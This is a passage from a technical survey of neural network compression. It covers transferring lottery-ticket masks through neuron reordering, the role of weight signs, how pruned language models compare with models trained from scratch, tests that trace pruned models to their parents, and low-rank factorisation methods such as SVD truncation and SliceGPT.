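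The method also requires training B to the end as a dense network, because the matching uses B's final activations. Adnan and colleagues tried matching A to a B that had made only five passes through the data. With 90% of the weights removed, this kept about half of the gain from reordering, and with 95% removed it kept almost none, though results varied considerably between runs. They say they aim to explain why masks fail on new weights, not to make training more efficient.

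On ImageNet, reordering recovered a little over a quarter of the gap. After 25 of 80 passes, a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed reached 70.7% accuracy as a ticket, 66.4% with the reordered mask and 64.8% with the unaltered one. Adnan and colleagues suspect the matching was poor, because they used only a small part of the training images for it and a larger barrier remained between the aligned networks. The rest of the gap could also come from features of the mask that suit only A, which no reordering would transfer.

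### One reordering for the whole of training

The method relies on the non-obvious assumption that a reordering computed from two finished networks also suits their early weights. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues had tested this in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), using pairs of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. Without alignment, the error barrier between two trained networks was about 70 percentage points. A single reordering, computed at the end of training, reduced it to between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. The same reordering also aligned copies that had branched off from the two networks after about five passes through the data and then been trained on the examples in a different order.

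The same reordering aligned the sparse networks made by iteratively pruning the two dense networks, and it worked better than a reordering computed from the sparse networks themselves. Weight matching worked just as well when Sharma and colleagues removed the smallest weights beforehand, but less well when they removed random weights. The alignment therefore depends mainly on large weights, which are the ones a magnitude mask keeps.

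Sharma and colleagues then transferred masks from one network to the other. With reordering, rewound VGG-16 networks matched the dense network's accuracy until only 6.8% of the weights remained, but without it they fell short at every sparsity. A transferred mask maintained accuracy at higher sparsities than a mask made from the second network itself by removing the same share of weights in one step. This result is stronger than the one Adnan and colleagues got with ResNets, but it resembles theirs for VGG-11, where the reordered mask gave nearly the same accuracy as the ticket (91.0% against 91.1%, with 90% of the weights removed and k = 50).

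If all trained networks were reorderings of one solution, matching A and B each to a third network, C, would also align them with each other. Sharma and colleagues found much higher barriers this way than when they matched A to B directly, although the barriers fell with width. They note that the matching algorithms may be the cause. So far there is good evidence that pairs of networks can share a mask, but not that each task has one standard mask.

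A shared mask doesn't determine what the network learns either. Adnan and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights, each with its own reordered version of the same mask. Their predictions differed from each other on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than those of separately pruned networks and about three times as much as those of repeated runs of one ticket. Part of this difference comes from their lower accuracy. But averaging their predictions raised accuracy from 89.4% to 91.8%, so their errors differed enough for averaging to correct some of them.

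The same initial weights can lead to several good masks. In *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, Paganini and Forde (2020) pruned a small MNIST classifier by various methods, always from the same starting weights. They measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights both keep divided by the number at least one keeps. Two random masks that each keep 10% of the weights would score about 0.05. Some of the pruned networks performed similarly although their masks had little or no overlap. Low overlap between the masks from two runs would therefore not show that the runs had found unrelated solutions.

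### How many weights each layer keeps

Some of the information in a mask doesn't depend on neuron positions. Pruning usually removes more weights from some layers than from others, and these proportions can be copied to any network of the same shape. To test whether only the proportions matter, researchers shuffle the mask within each layer, which keeps the same number of weights in that layer but in random positions.

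Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested this with four methods that choose a mask before training. SNIP keeps the weights whose product with their gradient is largest, GraSP is meant to preserve the strength of the gradients, SynFlow favours weights on strong paths from input to output, and the fourth method keeps the largest random weights. Neither shuffling the masks nor drawing new random weights lowered accuracy for any of the four. GraSP was equally accurate when it removed the weights it was designed to keep.

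With magnitude pruning after training, by contrast, ResNet-20 matched the full network's accuracy with up to 73.8% of its weights removed, but only up to 49% when the mask was shuffled or the weights were replaced with new random ones. The proportion of weights removed from each layer doesn't explain this advantage. On the ResNets, GraSP's layer proportions were the closest to those of magnitude pruning after training, yet GraSP wasn't the most accurate of the early pruning methods.

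*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a partial explanation for the early methods: reinitializing the weights or shuffling the mask within a layer doesn't change the distribution of the layer's remaining weights very much.

*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that lottery tickets reset to step 0 also kept their accuracy after shuffling, although their masks came from trained networks. They did just as well when the pruning step used images with scrambled pixels and random labels. Su and colleagues then drew random masks without using any data, setting the share of weights kept in each layer by a formula. In a ResNet with L layers, the share that layer l keeps is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except in the last layer, where it is fixed at 30%. For example, the first four layers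 of a five-layer network would keep shares in the ratio 30 : 20 : 12 : 6. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the full network reached 94.6%.

| Sparse network | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reset to step 0 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Random mask, proportions from the formula | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Random mask, equal proportions | 91.8 | 90.1 | 86.5 |
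| Pruned network that keeps its trained weights | 94.1 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| The same, with those weights shuffled within layers | 92.4 | 91.3 | 88.5 |

So a ticket reset to step 0 was no better than a random mask with sensible proportions. The networks in the last two rows repeat the full learning-rate schedule after pruning. Keeping the trained weights in place gave a clear advantage, and shuffling them among the remaining positions removed it.

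These results do not explain the gain from reordering a mask. Reordering moves entries within a layer but doesn't change how many weights the layer keeps, so Adnan and colleagues' reordered and unaltered masks keep the same proportion of weights in each layer. In both sets of experiments, positions hardly mattered in ResNets at step 0, but they matter once the weights have trained for a while. Su and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Morcos and colleagues in which shuffling within layers hurt heavily pruned networks that had been rewound to an early step instead of step 0.

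Frankle and colleagues left open whether any method could find position-specific masks before training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports a method that can. On CIFAR-10, its masks for ResNet-20 consistently did better than shuffled versions of those masks and better than the same masks with new random weights, especially at high sparsity. The method kept a similar proportion of weights in each layer as other methods did, so its advantage probably comes from which individual weights it keeps. A mask can therefore depend on particular initial weights even if the dense network is never trained.

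### The signs of the weights

In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) asked what a mask needs besides the positions of the weights. They took masks from three methods that use dense training or dense gradients to find a sparse network: AC/DC, which alternates between dense and sparse training; RiGL, which moves connections during training; and STR, which gradually pushes weights to zero. They trained new ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet under these masks, with 90% of the weights removed. Some started with the signs (plus or minus) of the earlier network's weights but random magnitudes, and others with its magnitudes but random signs.

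| Starting weights under the learned mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy of the original method) | 74.7 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| Signs after 10 passes, random magnitudes | 74.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.9 | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.6 | 71.9 | 68.4 |

The signs alone restored the original accuracy, while the magnitudes barely helped. Part of the reason may be that rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the magnitudes of its weights but not their signs, and leaves the network's function unchanged. With entirely random weights, the learned masks did no better than a random mask.

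About half of the final signs differed from the initial ones, as expected by chance, so the initial weights did not determine them. Most of the changes happened within the first ten passes, after which the signs were largely stable. This may be why tickets and reordered masks need weights from a little way into training. When Gadhikar and colleagues trained sparse networks from random weights, many signs kept changing after the tenth pass.

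Adnan and colleagues reorder the mask to fit the neurons of a new network. Gadhikar and colleagues instead copy the signs of the earlier network's weights, which makes the new network's neurons take on the roles that the old mask assigns to them. Copying signs needs no alignment, but it takes one more bit per weight from the earlier network, so the result is even less like a small network trained from scratch.

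Gadhikar and colleagues also tried to help sparse networks find good signs by themselves. They replaced each weight θ with a product of two trainable numbers, m·w. For a given gradient, θ then moves at a speed proportional to √(θ² + β), where β = m² − w². If β is zero, a weight slows down as it approaches zero and can't cross it. Noise and weight decay shrink β during training, so the method regularly resets it to 1 without changing θ. This improved sparse training from random weights, even with random masks, but accuracy stayed below that of methods that start with a dense network. They also prove that no reparameterisation of this kind can fully replace the way dense training corrects signs.

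## Pruned models against models of the same size trained from scratch

Structured pruning produces a smaller dense network, which can be trained further from its inherited weights or retrained from random ones. Comparing the two versions shows how much the inherited weights help. In image classifiers, they often helped little. In language models, they give better performance at the start, and longer training from scratch closes the gap in some cases but not others. The little direct evidence on the weights suggests that the two versions don't end up with similar weights, even when they are equally accurate.

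### Inherited weights in image classifiers

Pruning methods are designed to keep the parent's most important weights, on the assumption that the small network needs them. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this assumption with six structured methods and one unstructured method. They fine-tuned each pruned network from its inherited weights and also trained a network of the same shape from new random weights. One scratch run made as many passes through the data as the parent's training had. A longer run used about as much computation as the parent's training, but on ImageNet it was limited to twice as many passes.

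The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent.

| What pruning removed | Network and data | Parent | Fine-tuned | Scratch, same passes | Scratch, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.3 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| 50% of channels | VGG-11, ImageNet | 70.8 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| 80% of channels | PreResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| 95% of single weights | PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
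| 60% of single weights | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 74.9 |

After structured pruning, networks trained from random weights did at least as well as those that inherited their weights in nearly every case, and much better when few channels remained. After unstructured pruning, the randomly initialized networks mostly matched the others on the CIFAR datasets, though not always at 95% sparsity, and usually did worse on ImageNet. These randomly initialized sparse networks were not strictly trained from scratch, because they reused the pruned network's mask.

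A dense network can also inherit layer widths from the parent, not just weights. When Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the channels from VGG-16 in five separate runs, the second to fourth layers stayed almost intact each time, while the tenth to twelfth shrank from 512 channels to between 48 and 63. VGG networks with widths found this way needed about a fifth as many parameters as networks narrowed evenly across layers to reach the same accuracy, even when both started from random weights. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) also notes that a pruned structure contains knowledge from the parent's training.

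The useful information from pruning is how much of each layer to keep, not which particular neurons. Liu and colleagues took the layer proportions from a pruned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and applied them to VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, where they still clearly beat narrowing every layer equally. In ResNets and DenseNets, pruning tended to remove similar shares of every layer, and the resulting architectures were often no better than evenly pruned ones.

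### Training budget and learning rate

The result can depend on how long the scratch network trains. Liu and colleagues compared a version of VGG-16 with fewer channels against the full network on ImageNet. The smaller network was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one when fine-tuned from inherited weights. When trained from scratch, it was 2.8 points less accurate after the usual number of passes through the data, but 0.2 points more accurate after a longer schedule. A small network does less computation per image, so training it for the same number of passes uses less total computation than training the full network.

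The learning rate can also favour either the pruned network or the one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning usually runs at a low rate to preserve the inherited weights. Liu and colleagues used the lowest rate from the parent's training, whereas they trained the scratch networks on a full schedule starting at a high rate. Extending fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 160 passes changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 points, but this doesn't show what a higher rate would have achieved.

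*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion for channel pruning, that fine-tuned networks do better than networks trained from scratch. It lists Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning schedule for one of the ResNet-34 networks as 20 passes at a constant learning rate of 0.001. A poor schedule could explain part of the disagreement. For example, Su and colleagues repeated the full training schedule after unstructured pruning, and their networks did benefit from keeping their trained weights in place.

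Other studies also disagree. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) found random weights at least as good as inherited ones at every degree of compression it tested. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reported that newer methods, which adapt the weights and the mask to each other during training, do better than random reinitialisation. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found in its own comparison that fine-tuning generally did better, by a wide margin on ImageNet. The image experiments therefore don't support a general rule that inherited weights are useless.

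The learning rate also affects how much the initial weights matter. Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, then trained the remaining network from its original initial weights, as in a lottery ticket, and from new random ones. With an initial learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 90.9% accuracy and the new ones 89.7%. With a rate of 0.1, accuracy rose to 91.8% and 91.7%, nearly eliminating the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the final weights closer to their initial values.

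### Six ways to halve a language model

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for language models in 2026. They trained a parent with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens of web text, used six methods to remove about half of it, and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion new tokens. They also trained models from scratch, in a short run on only those 50 billion tokens and a long run on all 250 billion. They chose each run's learning rate from five values based on the loss in a brief trial, so neither the pruned models nor the scratch models had to use a rate that suited the other.

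The table shows what each method removes. Feedforward channels are the neurons in the layers that alternate with attention. The parent has 14,336 of them per layer and 32 attention heads.

| Method | How it chooses | What remains at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Removes the consecutive layers whose loss hurts least | 16 of 32 layers |
| Minitron-width | Removes channels with the smallest activations | Vectors of 3,072 dimensions, 9,216 feedforward channels |
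| FLAP | Removes channels that vary little and feed into small weights | Vectors of 4,096 dimensions, 20 heads, 6,656 feedforward channels |
| Sheared LLaMA | Trains a mask over parts of the network, with a penalty for missing the target shape | Vectors of 3,456 dimensions, 7,552 feedforward channels |
| Wanda | Removes weights with the smallest product of weight and input size | All dimensions, half the weights |
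| SparseGPT | Removes weights so that each layer's output changes least, and adjusts the others to compensate | All dimensions, half the weights |

The four methods at the top are structured, and the other two remove single weights. Wanda gives the weight from input j to neuron i the score

score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j over a set of sample texts. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and 2 on inputs of size 10 and 1. The scores are 5 and 2, so Wanda removes the weight of 2, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the 0.5. Wanda compares scores only among the incoming weights of one neuron. Rescaling neurons without changing the network's function therefore doesn't affect which weights it removes, because a larger input comes with a smaller weight.

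Both sparse methods also have a 2:4 variant, which keeps exactly two of every four weights. Some graphics chips can run this pattern faster than arbitrary sparsity.

### Accuracy after short and long training from scratch

Xu and colleagues measured average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and perplexity on the text collection WikiText-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Each group of three numbers in the table shows results for the pruned and retrained model, the scratch run on 50 billion tokens, and the scratch run on 250 billion tokens, in that order.

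| Method | Average accuracy, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 64.4 / 60.7 / 66.2 | 9.41 / 10.77 / 9.01 |
| Minitron-width | 66.3 / 59.9 / 67.5 | 9.01 / 11.17 / 8.69 |
| FLAP | 66.5 / 57.7 / 65.1 | 7.97 / 11.34 / 8.82 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 65.9 / 58.4 / 65.3 | 8.63 / 11.28 / 8.85 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 66.7 / 61.5 / 66.2 | 9.15 / 10.55 / 8.60 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 68.1 / 61.6 / 67.2 | 8.37 / 10.66 / 8.57 |
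| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 66.7 / 62.1 / 67.1 | 8.90 / 10.54 / 8.65 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 67.5 / 61.9 / 66.3 | 8.44 / 10.47 / 8.59 |

Every pruned model beat the short training run from scratch, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. The long run from scratch overtook both Minitron models but not the models made by unstructured pruning. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training can replace what a model inherits through structured pruning, but not what it inherits through unstructured pruning, which is finer-grained.

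FLAP and Sheared LLaMA are exceptions to this summary. Both use structured pruning, yet both stayed ahead of the long scratch run in accuracy and perplexity. FLAP had the lowest perplexity of all the pruned models, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a caveat in an appendix. So how the removed pieces are chosen seems to matter, as well as their size.

Some of the differences in accuracy are small. The sampling error on the individual benchmarks ranges from 0.4 to 2.2 points. If these errors are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is as large as Sheared LLaMA's lead. FLAP's lead of 1.4 points comes mostly from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it was 8.7 points ahead. Its average lead on the other seven benchmarks was only 0.3 points, so the perplexity results are better evidence for FLAP than the accuracies.

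Accuracies are also hard to compare between methods. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA score clearly lower than the rest on the OpenBookQA benchmark, even in the scratch runs. A difference in scoring could explain this, and it would lower their averages without affecting the comparison between pruning and training from scratch for either shape.

### What the long run does and does not match

The long scratch run uses as many tokens as the pruning pipeline but less computation. For a fixed length of text, the parent performs 32.9 trillion operations and the 16-layer model 17.5 trillion. The computation used to train the parent and retrain the pruned model would be enough to train the 16-layer model from scratch on about 430 billion tokens.

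Xu and colleagues trained the four structured shapes from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens. Accuracy rose to 67.3% for Minitron-depth's shape, 68.5% for Minitron-width's, 66.9% for FLAP's and 67.0% for Sheared LLaMA's. All but FLAP's were clearly more accurate than the pruned models retrained on 50 billion tokens, and FLAP's was about level. The pruned FLAP model still had lower perplexity (7.97 against 8.28), although training FLAP's shape from scratch used nearly a fifth more computation than the whole FLAP pipeline.

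Longer retraining also narrowed the gap but did not always close it. The pruned Minitron-depth model led its scratch counterpart by 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens each, 3.7 points after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. For FLAP, the leads were 16.4, 9.2 and 3.8 points. The pruned models' parent had already trained on an extra 200 billion tokens, so even the results at 500 billion don't separate the benefit of a large parent from that of more data.

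Other choices favoured pruning. For Minitron-width, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, Xu and colleagues pruned Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B to several shapes and kept the one with the lowest loss before retraining. That shape may not be the best one for a model trained from scratch.

For the sparse methods, the scratch runs reused the pruned model's mask with new random weights, and sparse networks are often hard to train from such a start. A dense model with the same number of weights is therefore another useful comparison. The dense network with Minitron-width's shape, trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, reached 67.5% accuracy and a perplexity of 8.69. The unstructured Wanda model was still slightly better, with 68.1% accuracy and a perplexity of 8.37.

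Pruning compares better with training from scratch when the parent model is stronger. When Xu and colleagues pruned Meta's own model with Minitron-width and retrained it on 50 billion tokens, its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 68.5% for a model trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens. This comparison doesn't count Meta's much longer training run, so it is relevant to a developer who already has the parent but doesn't show that pruning uses data more efficiently overall.

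Xu and colleagues list further limitations. They used one parent architecture, one text corpus and one data order, and did not measure how much results vary between runs. They tried only one way of drawing random weights and mention µP among the alternatives that might help the scratch models. They also left out distillation after pruning, which recent structured pruning methods often include and which might help the pruned models.

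### Removing more than half

Minitron-depth lost its advantage as it removed more of the parent, but Minitron-width did not. The table gives the pruned model's lead over a scratch model of the same shape, with 50 billion tokens for each. A positive lead in perplexity means that the pruned model had lower perplexity.

| Pruning ratio | Layers left, depth pruning | Lead in accuracy / perplexity | Dimensions left, width pruning | Lead in accuracy / perplexity |
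|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 3.7 / 1.36 | 3,072 | 6.4 / 2.16 |
| 62.5% | 8 | 1.2 / 0.81 | 2,432 | 8.0 / 3.61 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.7 / 0.21 | 1,792 | 5.0 / 3.49 |
| 81.3% | 2 | −0.2 / −0.32 | 1,536 | 5.1 / 4.37 |

Xu and colleagues' main finding, that pruned models lose their advantage at a pruning ratio of about 81%, therefore applies only to depth pruning. In their appendix, width-pruned models keep a lead at every ratio. One possible reason is that two layers can't carry out a calculation that the parent spread over 32, whereas a narrow network with all 32 layers might still follow the same steps in order. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

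In the width-pruning results, the model pruned by 62.5% ended with a perplexity of about 8.6, better than the 9.0 of the larger model pruned by 50%, even though the larger model was more accurate. Something may have gone wrong with the 50% model's perplexity. If so, the fact that the long scratch run beat it is weaker evidence about structured pruning in general.

### Useful weights in a network that no longer works

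Inherited weights can help even when pruning has destroyed the parent's abilities. Right after Minitron-width halved the parent, the pruned model's average accuracy was 33.5%, about the level of guessing, and its perplexity was above 36,000. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, its accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 59.9% for the model trained from scratch. The unstructured Wanda model, by contrast, had 64.3% accuracy without retraining, not far below the parent's 68.6%.

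These weights can therefore be useful even when the pruned network no longer computes roughly what its parent did. The network may retain features that later layers can no longer use correctly, and retraining may restore the connections between them faster than it could learn the features. Xu and colleagues measured only performance, so this explanation is a guess.

A related technique uses a large model only as a source of starting weights. *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (Xu et al., 2024) selected weights from large pretrained models by a simple rule and found that small models trained better from them than from the usual random weights. The small model starts with inherited weights in known positions, but training can change them.

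The same is true of every retrained pruned model. At the highest ratio of depth pruning, the pruned model, which started with two of the parent's layers, had an average accuracy of 48.1%, and the scratch model, which started with random weights, had 48.3%. We can't tell from these scores whether retraining erased that difference in starting weights or left two quite different networks that perform equally well.

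### Comparing the weights directly

Liu and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights in VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Pruned networks had far fewer weights near zero than the unpruned network, whether they had been fine-tuned or trained from random weights. After unstructured pruning, the fine-tuned network had almost no weights near zero, and its histogram differed markedly from the histogram of the network trained from random weights.

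Xu and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the inherited values matter. But a gap around zero is to be expected in the pruned models, because unstructured magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero and fine-tuning at a low learning rate moves the rest only slightly. Training from scratch starts with random weights, which have no such gap.

A better test tries to match individual neurons. *Independence Tests for Language Models* does this for models whose feedforward neurons compute two weighted sums of their inputs, a "gate" value and an "up" value. The neuron applies a nonlinearity to the gate value and multiplies the result by the up value. Reordering the neurons moves both sets of weights together, which suggests the following test:

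1. Run both models on the same text and record the gate and up values in one block of each.
2. Pair the neurons of the two blocks by the similarity of their gate values.
3. Pair them again, using only the up values.
4. Measure how far the two pairings agree.

If the small model inherited its neurons, both pairings should usually lead to the same neuron in the parent. For h neurons, the measure of agreement is the rank correlation

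r = 1 − 6·Σᵢ dᵢ² / (h·(h² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the positions of the two partners found for neuron i. Suppose four neurons have partners 3, 1, 4 and 2 by their gate values. If the up values give the same partners, r is 1. If they give 3, 1, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 8 and r is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The test converts r into a score that behaves like a p-value, so a score near zero means that agreement this strong would be very unlikely between unrelated models.

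The method traced the layers of Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B and showed which neurons Meta had probably kept. The matched neurons were spread across all 14,336 positions in the parent's first feedforward layer, so Meta hadn't simply taken the first 8,192. The method also found matching blocks between Llama-2-7B and the two Sheared LLaMA models, which were pretrained further after pruning (*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, 2026), and between Llama 3.1 and a version of it pruned by Minitron-depth.

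Inherited neurons can therefore remain recognisable after retraining. A related test for models of equal shape checks whether neurons are still in their original positions. It easily linked Llama-2-7B to Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it by training on a further 750 billion tokens. That is 15 times as many tokens as Xu and colleagues used for retraining in their main comparison, which suggests that inherited neurons can survive much longer training, though Llemma had not been pruned and learning rates may have differed.

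A pruned model's weights can be recognisably related to its parent's without being close to them. With 8,192 neurons, a correlation of only 0.1 between the two pairings would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. A tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence that two models are related, but a poor measure of how closely.

The test can also detect a relation when the layer it examines inherited no weights. In one experiment, *Independence Tests for Language Models* replaced single feedforward layers of a Llama-2 descendant with layers twice as wide, which started from random weights and were trained to imitate the old layers' outputs. The test still matched each new layer to the corresponding layer of Llama-2-7B, with a score below the smallest number the computer could represent. Training a new layer to imitate an old one can apparently recover something like the old layer's individual neurons.

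Ordinary training on the same text didn't produce such a match. In a control experiment, two models with the seven-billion-parameter OLMo architecture started from different random weights and trained on the same dataset in different orders. After 0.1, 1, 10 and 18 billion tokens, the scores were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Four independent random scores would include at least one that low about one time in ten. Across 141 pairs of independently trained models, the scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models.

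Other weight comparisons can fail to detect that a pruned model came from a larger one. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes several such comparisons, including one that compares attention weights and one that correlates statistics of each layer's parameters. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that scores on two parameter-based measures collapsed under aggressive structured pruning, while its own measure, based on how attention behaves, stayed at or above 0.988 for the pruned models it tested. A low score on a weight comparison may therefore result from the change in the network's shape rather than a loss of inherited neurons.

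Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues aligned a retrained pruned model with a scratch model of the same shape. The closest evidence suggests that the two would not match neuron by neuron, since pruned models keep recognisable neurons from their parents and independently trained models show no clear correspondence. But the OLMo control covered only the early part of training, and comparing individual neurons would miss features that one model keeps in a single neuron and the other spreads over several. A direct experiment could align Xu and colleagues' pruned FLAP model with its scratch counterpart and check whether the distance left after alignment is larger than between two scratch models with different random seeds.

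## Low-rank factorisation after training and from the start

Low-rank factorisation replaces a weight matrix with two thin matrices. These can approximate the weights of a trained parent, or they can start from random values, with no parent. In both cases the layer has the same number of inputs and outputs as it would with the full matrix, and only the dimension between the two factors is smaller. The two methods can produce different matrices that perform about equally well, but most of the evidence for this comes from measuring performance, and hardly any from comparing the directions that the matrices use.

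### Truncating a trained matrix

Any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition (SVD) describes a matrix using perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, all of length 1. The matrix maps each vᵢ to uᵢ multiplied by the singular value σᵢ. Truncation to rank r keeps the r largest singular values and their directions and drops the rest.

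The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2. Keeping only the piece with singular value 4 gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). Its four entries are off by 1, −1, −1 and 1. The squares of these errors add up to 4, the square of the dropped singular value, and no other matrix of rank 1 comes closer. The squared singular values of the original add up to 20, and the truncated matrix keeps 16 of that, or 80%, a share often called the energy.

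An n by m matrix has n·m weights, while its two factors at rank r have r·(n + m). For a square matrix, the factors have fewer weights only if r is less than half the width, so factorising a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 2,048 saves no weights.

### From weight error to output error

The closest low-rank matrix doesn't always give the closest outputs, because a layer's inputs vary more along some directions than others. Suppose the inputs to the matrix above vary independently along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a mean square of 1 along the first and 9 along the second.

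| Direction kept | Squared error in weights | Mean squared error in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), singular value 4 | 4 | 4·9 = 36 |
| (1, −1), singular value 2 | 16 | 16·1 = 16 |

Truncation keeps the first direction, which more than doubles the output error compared with keeping the second. Activation-aware methods correct for this by measuring the inputs on sample data. If C is the average of x·xᵀ over the inputs x, they can truncate W·C^(1/2) instead of W and then multiply the result by C^(−1/2). In the example, C^(1/2) stretches the second direction by a factor of 3, so the singular values become 4 and 6 and truncation keeps the second direction.

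This recipe gives the smallest average error in the layer's outputs, but not necessarily the smallest loss for the whole network, because later layers may amplify some errors and suppress others. Factorised layers of the same shape and rank take the same compute to run however one computes the factors. Researchers therefore compare methods for compressing trained language models by the quality of the approximation. *AA-SVD* (2026) reports this quality as its main advantage when compression is aggressive.

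### Rotating and slicing a transformer

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, applied the same idea to a transformer's residual stream, which one can rotate without changing what the network computes. SliceGPT first uses this freedom to collect the unimportant directions in a few coordinates, then deletes those coordinates:

1. Run sample texts through the model and record the stream X at a block.
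2. Compute XᵀX, summed over the texts, and find its eigenvectors, which are the directions along which the stream is most and least active.
3. Rotate the stream so that these directions become its coordinates, sorted by activity.
4. Delete the least active coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the matrices that read from the stream and write to it.

The most active directions differed from block to block, so each block has its own rotation. An extra matrix between blocks converts the stream from one set of coordinates to the next.

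The rotation makes a large difference. When Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the columns with the smallest weights without rotating first, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose into the thousands after a few deletions. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-2 models after rotation and slicing, without retraining.

| Parameters | Original | 25% of directions deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 5.47 | 7.24 | 8.12 |
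| 13 billion | 4.88 | 6.30 | 6.99 |
| 70 billion | 3.32 | 4.60 | 5.05 |

Ashkboos and colleagues acknowledge that small dense models do better than larger ones, of up to 13 billion parameters, cut to a similar size. The largest model still had about 51.6 billion parameters after 30% of its directions were deleted, but its perplexity was slightly worse than that of the original 13-billion-parameter model. A little fine-tuning brought its average accuracy on five benchmarks to 74.3%, compared with 76.6% for the uncut model. The fine-tuning data resembled the benchmarks, which probably helped.

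Each weight in a sliced model is a weighted sum of many of the parent's weights, so comparing the two models position by position would show no relation. Anyone with a record of the rotations could still recompute the sliced weights exactly from the parent's. But a sliced model also has extra matrices between its blocks that an ordinary narrow transformer lacks, which makes it harder to compare with a model trained from scratch.

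### Comparing two factorisations

Factors with different entries can give the same product, because U·V equals (U·A)·(A⁻¹·V) for any invertible r by r matrix A. For example, the matrix whose rows are both (2, 2) is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), and also the column (20, 20) times the row (0.1, 0.1). At rank 512, A has 262,144 entries, and almost any values for them make A invertible.

Different conventions therefore give different factors for the same truncated matrix. *Multi-Aspect Knowledge Distillation for Language Model with Low-rank Factorization* (2026) multiplies the singular values into the first factor, which in the example gives (2.83, 2.83) and (0.71, 0.71). *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the square root of each singular value into both factors, which makes both (1.41, 1.41).

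One can compare the products instead, or the subspaces that the factors span. Multiplying U by A mixes its columns but doesn't change the set of output directions they can produce. To measure how much two such subspaces overlap, choose perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each, put them in the columns of matrices P and Q, and compute

overlap = ‖PᵀQ‖² / r

This is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, it is r/n on average, so the chance level for rank 512 in 4,096 dimensions is 0.125. If the two networks were trained independently, their neurons have to be aligned first, because reordering neurons changes the subspaces.

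### Why thin factors train differently

Suppose we train U and V directly, with W = U·Vᵀ (the second factor is now written with a transpose, so that both factors are tall). Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. A small step with learning rate η changes the product by approximately

−η·(G·V·Vᵀ + U·Uᵀ·G)

Ordinary training would change the weight matrix by −η·G, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient with respect to that matrix. When the matrix is a product of two thin factors, each part of the change is limited to directions that one of the factors already contains.

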